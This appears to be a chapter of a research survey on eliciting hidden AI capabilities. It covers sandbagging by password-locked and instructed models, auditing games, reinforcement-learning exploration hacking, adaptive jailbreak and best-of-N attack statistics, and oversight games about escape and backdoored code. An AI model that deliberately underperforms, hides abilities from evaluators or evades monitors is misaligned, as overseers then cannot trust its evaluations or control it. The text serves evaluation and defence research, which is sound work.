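Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models that underperform on purpose for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) because few natural examples were known. In one example they cite, some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

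A password-locked model performs well on a task when the prompt contains a certain password and poorly when it does not. Greenblatt and colleagues locked skills such as writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Without the password, the models performed like much weaker ones. The researchers knew each model's true ability from its score with the password, and they tested whether an elicitation method could reach that score without it. The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is

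recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (password score − locked score).

This is the performance gap recovered from weak-to-strong training again, with the password score as the ceiling.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one easily recognisable group of problems also unlocked others, and it could unlock skills that the researchers had locked with a different password.

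However, training on good demonstrations did not always restore full performance. Models trained on reference explanations of coding mistakes never reached the score they got with the password, probably because they could not imitate those explanations well. They came very close when trained on explanations from an unlocked version of the same model, which a real evaluator would not have.

Poor demonstrations recovered much less. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which is weaker than the locked models are with their passwords. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their password scores, and adding more demonstrations did not close the gap. Reinforcement learning, which needed only a way to recognise good answers, recovered most of the hidden ability as long as the initial demonstrations were not too poor.

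Even the best human demonstrations of a superhuman skill are worse than what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

### Prompting, steering and noise

Fine-tuning takes demonstrations and access to the weights, so researchers have looked for less demanding methods. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. It tested all three on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind that was harder to elicit. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the true ability of both kinds, but steering did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind. Combining techniques seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators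 can do it.

A stranger method is to damage the model slightly. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model they might disrupt the sandbagging before they destroy the skill, so its score would rise. They added increasing amounts of noise and calculated an improvement ratio,

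ξ = best score with noise / score without noise.

Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.07 on three multiple-choice benchmarks. When told to answer badly, the same models had ratios from 1.18 to 10.3. The 10.3 is so high partly because that model scored so badly before the noise was added. The single password-locked model tested had a ratio of 2.7.

Even useless noise can give a ratio slightly above 1, because the numerator is the best of about 500 noisy scores, and some of those will be high by chance. The test therefore depends on how far a sandbagger's ratio exceeds an honest model's, and this difference can be small for models trained to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested a variant of the method on two such models. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well. Models that were only instructed to sandbag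 typically had ratios of about 2.

The method has worked better elsewhere. In a later version of their noise paper, Tice and colleagues (2025) report that it recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where the model underperformed without being told to. Noise seems worth trying because of this result and because it needs no demonstrations, but a score that doesn't rise is weak evidence that a model is honest.

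#### Switching off attention heads

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) targets attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text, rather than the whole network. The researchers recorded the heads' activity while a model tried to answer correctly and while it had an incentive to answer wrongly. When it had that incentive, heads that normally worked in groups were less closely coordinated. In all 16 comparisons, switching off the heads that changed most raised the model's score by more, on average, than switching off random heads. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

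Most of this evidence comes from models instructed to underperform. On four models trained to underperform, switching off the selected heads added at most 1.4 points to what prompting alone achieved. Retraining those heads did clearly better than prompting on only one of the four. Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim to show that the change in coordination causes sandbagging, so the result is better treated as a lead for further research than as a working test.

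They instructed one model, Qwen3-32B, to underperform and then fine-tuned it five separate times. Its accuracy on a set of science questions averaged 77% across those runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. An evaluator who fine-tuned the model only once could easily have concluded that it lacked the skill.

### The auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but a real evaluator would not. In December 2025, researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how much harder this makes the problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

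Two of the five models were sandbaggers. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Both did better with a password, which the blue team did not have. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign, although two had harmless quirks such as switching languages mid-answer. The tests covered reasoning, coding, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the blue team also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

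The blue team stated its confidence that each model was sandbagging. Its verdict counted as correct if that confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (correct) |
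| Maple | Benign | 91% (wrong) | 49% (correct) |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% (correct) | 49% (wrong) |
| Yew | Benign | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. It would have got three right by calling every model honest without examining any. The thresholds may have encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but they do not explain why it trusted Cedar.

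#### Phase one: reading and prompting

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. But the benign models made odd mistakes that looked deliberate. An AI agent helping to read the transcripts noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions and suggested that it might have aimed for 50% to avoid suspicion. Yew was the weak comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared much larger than it was. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed.

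Prompting also misled the team. The team expected a good prompt to help sandbaggers much more than honest models, but Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. Some prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses, also raised the scores of benign models. The team correctly concluded that Oak was sandbagging, but partly for the wrong reasons. It was 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges and 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was not.

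The best evidence came from probes that the blue team had trained to recognise dishonesty, which gave Cedar high scores across many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, so the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The blue team did better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, catching one of two sandbaggers without wrongly accusing any benign model. One of the sandbaggers sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

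#### Phase two: a single demonstration

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one test problem with a correct solution written by Claude Opus, a stronger model, and measured how much the score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by amounts that closely matched how much it had been sandbagging, and always ended up above its password scores.

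The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one hacking demonstration raised its score there by about 35 points, which they think would have persuaded the team. However, Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so by the formula for password-locked models, training recovered about 270% of the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on even a single example can improve a skill as well as reveal it, so much of the gain was probably new ability rather than ability Oak had been hiding.

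Training is better for fixing deliberate underperformance than for detecting it, because honest models also improve with training. One demonstration raised Baobab's science score by ten points, and the blue team still believed that Baobab was sandbagging. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the moves. A developer who only needs to know how well a model can perform doesn't need to know whether training removed deliberate underperformance or an innocent weakness, but someone deciding whether to trust the model does.

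Demonstrations from other tests helped only with Cedar. A science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and demonstrations from other tests barely improved its hacking score. Redwood Research's idea of concentrated underperformance predicts this result, because Oak wasn't sandbagging on the other subjects, so training on them had no sandbagging to correct.

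Training the two sandbaggers to stop refusing cut their refusals to almost zero but did not raise their test scores, most of which fell. Earlier studies had reported success with this kind of training, but the researchers note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. Tice and colleagues describe one such dataset as pairs of harmful questions and correct answers from the subject being tested. The correct answers may therefore have produced the improvement, as good demonstrations do. This makes a helpful-only model a poor safeguard against sandbagging, even though it is useful for getting past refusals.

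The researchers recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging by training on the test task itself, rather than on detecting it. That advice is sensible for tests with known answers. But the blue team needed a stronger model to write the demonstration, and an answer key to find which version of the trained model scored best on the test. Neither would be available if the task were to list all of the browser's flaws.

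### Why training should remove sandbagging

Redwood Research's essay on elicitation explains why a developer might expect fine-tuning to work on a model that nobody has deliberately locked. The developer could first try to show that sandbagging is unlikely, for instance because the model cannot work out how to do it or because its scores fall as problems get harder, as they usually do.

Both kinds of evidence have become weaker. According to the essay, models of its time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. But *Exploration Hacking* found in 2026 that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back in training when they know enough about their situation, though acting on such a plan takes more than reasoning about it. The auditing games showed that ordinary-looking scores prove little, since Cedar seemed less suspicious than three honest models.

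If a developer cannot rule out sandbagging, the alternative is to argue that training will remove it. That argument requires three things:

1. The model sandbags during training, if it would do so in the test.
2. The training signal punishes sandbagging, so a weaker answer gets a lower reward or counts as a larger error.
3. Training then removes the behaviour that the signal punishes.

#### Does sandbagging appear in training?

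If a developer draws the training and test tasks at random from the same large collection, a model that sandbags on one set will probably do so on the other. With only a few tasks, this can fail by chance, as Oak illustrates. The training and test sets may also differ in ways the developer did not intend. For example, a model may be able to detect that it did not write a demonstration. Redwood Research suggests inserting human-written passages into the model's answers at irregular points so that it cannot predict whose words come next.

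#### Does the signal punish it?

This part of the argument fails for superhuman tasks. Suppose the model can find 50 flaws in a program and the best human reviewers can find 20. If the company fine-tunes the model on the reviewers' lists, the training error is lowest when the model reports those 20 and withholds the other 30, because reporting the extra flaws would count as a mistake. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained their locked models on Llama 7B's answers.

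With reinforcement learning, the result depends on what the grader can check. If the model gets a point for each flaw that engineers confirm, a list of 50 flaws scores higher than a list of 20, so training penalises holding back even if the engineers couldn't have found the flaws themselves. But if the reward depends on how thorough the search looks to a person who cannot tell the two lists apart, both lists score the same and training does not favour the better one. It may even favour a persuasive list of 20 over an untidy list of 50.

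This step can therefore work even when a model is far better than its overseers, as long as they can recognise its best work. They cannot do that for advice on which safety experiments to run, for example, or for a judgment that no flaws remain. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) tested one such task, generating ideas for machine learning experiments, and found that training against a weaker model's scores did not reliably prevent poor work.

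#### Does training then remove it?

Redwood Research expects supervised fine-tuning to remove sandbagging quickly once the training signal penalizes it. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse", and developers need only a few examples to train away refusals. The single demonstration that worked on Cedar supports this. But a model that underperforms very rarely adds almost nothing to the average training error, so training does little to correct it. This matters if one dangerous success among hundreds of tasks would change a developer's decision.

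Reinforcement learning needs the model to show its ability at least occasionally. If the model does its best in a share q of its attempts, the chance of seeing this at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With 256 attempts, the chance is about 23% if q is one in a thousand and about 0.3% if q is one in 100,000. Unless developers can run far more attempts, the second model may look during training as if it has reached the limit of its ability.

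*Exploration Hacking* tested this on models that researchers had trained to underperform. Reinforcement learning restored the hidden ability in some of them but not others. Fine-tuning on good examples restored it quickly, even in models where reinforcement learning had failed. Greenblatt and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, so the result depends on the model being tested.

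Redwood Research suggests that overseers could point out a promising strategy, ask the model to try it, and check that it does. If the model still performs suspiciously badly, they could write better attempts for it to learn from. This seems a good remedy when the overseers know what a strong attempt looks like. On a superhuman task, they may not know which strategy to suggest, and their own attempts would again be poor demonstrations.

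### Abilities that no test can cover

Researchers instructed or trained almost all of these models to underperform. A model that sandbagged to protect its own goals might do so through a different mechanism and might respond differently to fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from such a model, although a model that had to reason its way to sandbagging might be easier to detect. The paper's two sandbagging models came from the same original model, and a single blue team examined them, so the results do not give a general detection rate.

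Success against an artificial sandbagger can also be misleading. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* (2026) describes training that seemed to stop models from sandbagging. The models underperformed because their system prompts told them to, and the training weakened their ability to follow system prompts in general. It did not make them averse to sandbagging, and might have had no effect on a model that sandbagged for another reason.

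Redwood Research thinks testing a few very different kinds of underperformance would largely answer this objection. If training works by punishing weak answers, the reason for the weakness should not matter much, and success on varied examples would support the view that training works this way. This position is reasonable for tasks where overseers can tell weak answers from strong ones, but more varied examples would not help where they cannot.

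Most of the tests also use problems with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions and coding exercises. The auditing games included no open-ended research.

Even a stress test that perfectly imitated natural sandbagging would have one gap, because researchers must observe an ability before they can hide it. The password score in the formula records what they observed. If a model has an ability that nobody has ever brought out, no one can lock it or say what full recovery would look like. The month-long learning on the job that worries Redwood Research may be such an ability. The browser's maker has the same problem on a smaller scale. To test whether its methods recover a complete list of flaws, it would need a program whose complete list it already knew. Its engineers could plant flaws in a copy of the browser and count how many the model reports, but they could plant only the kinds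 of flaw they had thought of.

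## Adaptive attackers, effort and the ability gap

Developers who test a safeguard only with familiar jailbreaks have the same problem as engineers who plant only familiar flaws. Security researchers deal with this problem by assuming a strong opponent who has studied the defense closely and has the resources to keep trying.

### Assuming a strong opponent

A defense should hold against an attacker who knows how it works and has ample computing power. This assumption comes from cryptography, and Nasr and colleagues trace it to an 1883 work by Auguste Kerckhoffs. Without it, a good test result may only mean that the testers were badly informed or ran out of money. A defense may still rely on attacks requiring a lot of computation, but the amount must be beyond the reach of current technology. Nasr and colleagues do not count a defense as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary AI chips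 can break it in a day.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues applied this standard to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but such tests typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, designed or adjusted for each defense, and their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defenses. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient grading does not explain the difference.

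Keeping a defense's design secret seems to add little protection. One of the defenses relied on a prompt hidden from attackers. An automated attack beat it 76% of the time without any details of the defense, and 95% of the time with them.

People were still the best attackers. More than 500 took part in a competition to break the defenses. On the cases where the researchers compared them with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A defense that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against people.

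The rule deliberately ignores how much effort an attack takes. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) compared the computing power that attackers and defenders need, using small models trained to sort text, for example into harmful and harmless. Larger models were only somewhat harder to fool. On spam detection, cutting the attack success rate from about 90% to about 10% required models roughly a thousand times larger. Training the models on attacks worked better, because each doubling of the computing power used for this training also doubled the amount an attacker needed. However, the defender used orders of magnitude more computing power than the attacker throughout. A large AI company can probably afford that against an amateur, but it is a poor position against a well-funded opponent.

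### Many tries at the same request

The simplest way to spend more effort is to try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gave the chance of seeing a sandbagging model do its best at least once during training. For an attacker with p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 10% after a hundred tries, 63% after a thousand, and 99% after five thousand. A benchmark that sends each request once could therefore show a success rate of 0.1% for a model that anyone with a simple script could probably break in an afternoon.

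In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once according to a crude judge that looked only for refusal phrases, and half did according to a stricter judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or off-topic, and each extra response gives a judge another chance to make a mistake. More tries can therefore raise both the real risk and the error in measuring it.

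The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that 1% of forbidden requests succeed one time in ten and the rest never do. The average success rate per try is still 0.001, but a thousand tries at every request would unlock only 1% of them instead of 63%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that any such variation in difficulty lowers the share unlocked, so the formula gives an upper limit for a given average p. An adaptive attacker can exceed that limit, because p rises as the attacker learns from each refusal.

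Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for the variation. They estimate how the chance of success is spread across requests, and then use the share S(n) of requests unlocked after n tries to predict the share after a larger number N:

1 − S(N) = (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Here α is small if many requests almost never succeed. For example, if attackers succeed on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000 tries. In their experiments, such predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the best attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

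### Recognizing the good answer

Overseers can repeat a request too. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of the problems. In areas without an automatic checker, though, common ways of choosing among the attempts stopped improving after a few hundred.

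One of those ways is a majority vote. Bay and Yearick point out that if a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, collecting more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win the vote.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how good the checker has to be. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems, and Hou compared several ways of choosing one answer per problem.

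| How the final answer was chosen | Share correct |
|---|---|
| One answer, with no choice | 21% |
| Majority vote | 46% |
| Perfect checker | 77% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts reversed | 29% |
| Checker with half of its verdicts reversed | 21% |
| Checker that looked only at the answer's format | 21% |

All of these methods except the first chose from the same 32 answers. Reversing one verdict in ten removed almost half of the overseer's possible gain, and a checker that looked only at format was no more useful than random guessing.

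The effect is worse when right answers are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and a judge accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. In a thousand tries, the judge will accept, on average, one right answer and about ten wrong ones. Someone who wants an exploit can run all eleven to find the one that works. An overseer who has only the judge's verdict must pick one, with a 9% chance of being right. More tries will not improve those odds, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

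Repetition can favor an attacker even when both sides can check every answer perfectly. If the browser contains 50 obscure flaws and each scan by the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any particular one, the browser's maker will find about 32 in a thousand scans and miss the other 18. A criminal needs only one of those 18, and a thousand scans of the repaired browser will almost certainly find one.

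### The ability gap

The number of tries matters less if the attacker is much less capable than the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker's chances depend on being more capable than the target. Their attackers were language models retrained not to refuse to take part. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four kinds of automated attack that imitate human red-teamers, allowing up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests.

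They measured ability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. To compare two scores, they first put each through the logit function,

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)),

which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. The gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

If the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.85, the logits are about 0.49 and 1.73, so the gap is about −1.25. A negative gap means the target is more capable.

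When Panfilov and colleagues plotted attack success against the gap, most targets followed an S-shaped curve. A much stronger attacker nearly always succeeded and a much weaker one nearly always failed, with a steep change in between. The typical curve for their targets was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For the gap of −1.25, the right-hand side is about −2.94, which corresponds to a success rate of 5%. The table gives the result for several pairs and uses the researchers' assumed score of 0.898 for a human red-teamer.

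| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (model) | 0.62 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 0.62 (model) | 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.62 (model) | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.898 (human) | 0.99 | −2.42 | Less than 1% |

On this forecast, human red-teamers will gradually stop succeeding as models overtake them. The curve for one family of open models also closely predicted the results for closed frontier models, which is some evidence for the curve beyond the original data.

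I would not put much weight on the last rows of the table, though. Near the top of the scale, the predicted success rate falls from 11% to under 1% because the target gets four more exam questions in a hundred right, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those. A fixed exam score also can't account for people learning from one another and reusing a trick that has worked once. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that new kinds of attack could shift the curve.

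Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers suspect that the models' safety training was responsible. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even harmless requests, and the developers of Llama 3 8B seem to have trained it on attacks. Later Llama models followed the usual curve again. A developer can therefore make a model more robust than its ability would suggest, but the next version may not have the same advantage.

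In the same experiments, a judge model scored each attempt during an attack. A better judge helped if the attacker could submit only one prompt. If all 25 attempts counted, the attacker did not need to know in advance which was best, and the choice of judge made almost no difference.

### The same gap for an overseer

In most of those attacker-target pairs, the attacker was weaker than the target. In superhuman elicitation, the overseer is also weaker than the model, so the overseer is unlikely to succeed if success follows a similar curve.

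In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tried to oversee a "Houdini" that tried to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers had to find a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge chose between two models defending opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looked for malicious behavior hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tried to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

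The researchers gave every model an Elo rating for each role, as chess federations do for players. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two ratings. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win one game in eleven. This is an S-shaped curve too, with the rating difference in place of the difference in logits.

They then estimated how well a model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard, predicted its rating in each role. They used these estimates to model oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time.

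With a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of stages, the modeled chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The chances fell as the gap grew.

A growing gap therefore tends to help someone defending a model against jailbreaks and to hurt someone overseeing it. But these were simplified games in which the researchers told the models to misbehave, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. How much general ability helped also depended on the game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did clearly better, while more capable Houdinis did hardly better than weak ones. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, but this was because they produced working backdoors more often, and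 those backdoors were no harder to spot.

### Stronger attackers

The jailbreak defender's advantage lasts only while the target is more capable than any model an attacker can get. On the typical curve, an attacker that scores 0.62 has a 5% success rate against a target that scores 0.85. If someone later releases an open-weight model that also scores 0.85, the rate rises to 31%, even though the target hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

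Even a weaker attacker gets some harmful outputs. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) used small open-weight models to automatically attack Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added the newer Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 forbidden requests. An output counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was harmful.

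With the two methods that Franco used against all three models, the success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Across all methods, Opus 4.8 produced 1,315 confirmed harmful outputs and Fable 5 produced 620. Fixed templates, which did not adapt to the request or the refusal, succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts. A developer who tested only with fixed templates would have concluded that both models were almost immune.

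The newest model did worst, so robustness did not rise steadily with each release. Part of the difference may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer one against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also returned nothing in 44% of the attempts. Among the attempts that got a reply, the most successful method worked about as often on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%). The study left out the filters and monitors that a developer adds to a public service, so attacks on the public products would probably succeed less often.

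A wider ability gap means fewer successful attacks but not necessarily less harm, because each success may do more damage. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models keep more of their ability under a jailbreak, and Gleave argues that larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting.

### Overseers with help

An overseer can get help when judging a stronger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Hearing from a single model that argued for one answer did not help. When groups of judges voted, with confident members'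 votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Those gains are real but still leave many mistakes, since guessing would give 50% accuracy. Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably. In one setup, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when an assistant helps a judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a second model, the assistant, criticized it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. The assistant helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Five combinations are too few to be sure that these two conditions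 determine whether an assistant helps, but it is sensible to test for them before relying on one.

Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. When right answers are rare, a reduction of that size can make an accepted answer much more likely to be right. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so the overseer may not need a long debate.

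Cooperation between models may suit the weakest judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the stronger models settle their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with cooperation, while stronger judges did slightly worse. The danger of cooperation is that the judge never hears about a mistake the models share.

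An overseer can also retrain the model, which changes how accurate the judge must be. Hou used the same faulty checkers for reinforcement learning as for choosing answers. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from a perfect checker, so the errors did no measurable harm. Choosing among 32 answers with that checker kept only 57% of the possible gain.

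Random errors average out in training. If a random share ε of verdicts is reversed, a right answer receives an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one receives ε. With ε = 0.1, these averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so over many examples training still favors right answers. The errors don't average out when someone uses the verdicts to choose a single answer, and a wrong answer can be chosen because its verdict happened to be reversed.

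Errors that always favor the same kind of wrong answer do not average out. Training with the checker that looked only at format kept 30% and 16% of the improvement, while the model learned to format its answers almost perfectly. Hou's model was small and the problems were easy to grade, but the distinction between scattered and consistent errors should hold more widely. An overseer can train with some confidence using a judge that makes scattered mistakes, but more training will make matters worse if the judge misses the same errors as everyone else in the company.

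Retraining and assistants can therefore narrow the gap for an overseer, as stronger models do for a jailbreaker, but only the jailbreaker can usually tell when the help has worked. A critic can show the browser's engineers that a reported flaw is false or point out one missing from the list, but if it finds no others, the list may still be incomplete.

### Where the worst-case rule fits elicitation

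The worst-case rule applies almost unchanged to tests of what criminals could get out of a model. The evaluator plays the attacker and should have the knowledge and resources an attacker has under that rule. An outside team with a week and a text-only connection is weaker than many of the attackers it is supposed to represent.

If the concern is that a model may underperform on purpose, it seems right to assume that it has learned how the tests work. Researchers publish their methods for detecting this behavior, known as sandbagging, and those papers may end up in training data. A test that works only on models that haven't learned about it could stop working without anyone noticing.

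The assumption of ample resources fits elicitation less well. A jailbreaker can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that works, while a sandbagging model in a test may get only one, with no feedback on whether the overseer was suspicious. Reinforcement learning comes closer to the worst case, because it samples huge numbers of answers and reinforces the ones that fool the judge. But it lacks a human attacker's ingenuity, as Lyu and colleagues' experiments with planted tricks showed.

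The rule can be far too pessimistic about honest mistakes. In the earlier example of polished wrong answers, an accepted answer was 92% likely to be right when few wrong answers were polished, and 18% likely when all of them were. An overseer who assumed that an adversary had polished every wrong answer would reject work that is usually good. That may be right for an irreversible safety decision, but it is wasteful if engineers can fix mistakes when they turn up.

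The rule can also direct effort at the wrong failure. Suppose the browser's model reports only the flaws a human reviewer would find, because it learned from human reviewers. A red team could attack the company's checks for months and find nothing wrong with them, since every flaw the model reports is real. The model needs better training or better tools, which a stronger defense would not provide.

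A stronger defense could even do harm here. The Llama 2 models may have owed some of their robustness to tending to refuse harmless requests. A judge hardened in the same way might reject any answer that looked strange. It would be hard to fool, but it might also reject a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

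## What a failed attempt proves about risk

Suppose a red team spends a month trying to get a working browser exploit out of a model and fails. The safeguards may be very good, the model may be unable to write such an exploit, or another team might have succeeded in an afternoon. The company needs to know which, because an attacker may eventually get past good safeguards but can't extract a skill the model doesn't have.

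### Three claims a test might support

Let p(x) be the chance that input x makes the model show a given behavior, and let F be the set of inputs that a person could feasibly use. For someone attacking a hosted model, x is a prompt, while an evaluator's x may also include tools and further training.

| Claim | In symbols | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Some feasible input produces the behavior | p(x) is well above 0 for at least one x in F | A jailbreaker, or an evaluator who wants to prove that a danger exists |
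| No feasible input produces it | p(x) is close to 0 for every x in F | A developer who says that the safeguards hold, or that the model lacks a dangerous skill |
| The model does the task reliably | The average of p(x) is close to 1 over the tasks people bring to it | An overseer who wants to use the work |

One success proves that some input works, provided the judge scored it correctly. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that evaluators need large samples only to estimate average performance. To find the most that an agent can do, they can run a few long, realistic tasks and intervene when a refusal or a CAPTCHA stops the agent for reasons unrelated to its skill.

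Failed attempts are harder to interpret than successful ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With better scaffolding from another group, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts, so the 5% was mostly a result of the first group's method.

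Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model may pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore manage the whole task for someone who supplies the right documents.

A failure still counts for something. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the team would have brought it out if so. After a failed attempt, the probability that the model has the ability is

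q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

Starting from q = 0.5, a failed attempt lowers the probability to 9% if the team has s = 0.9, but only to 41% if it has s = 0.3. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) remarks that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort put into asking, and this calculation is one way to make that precise.

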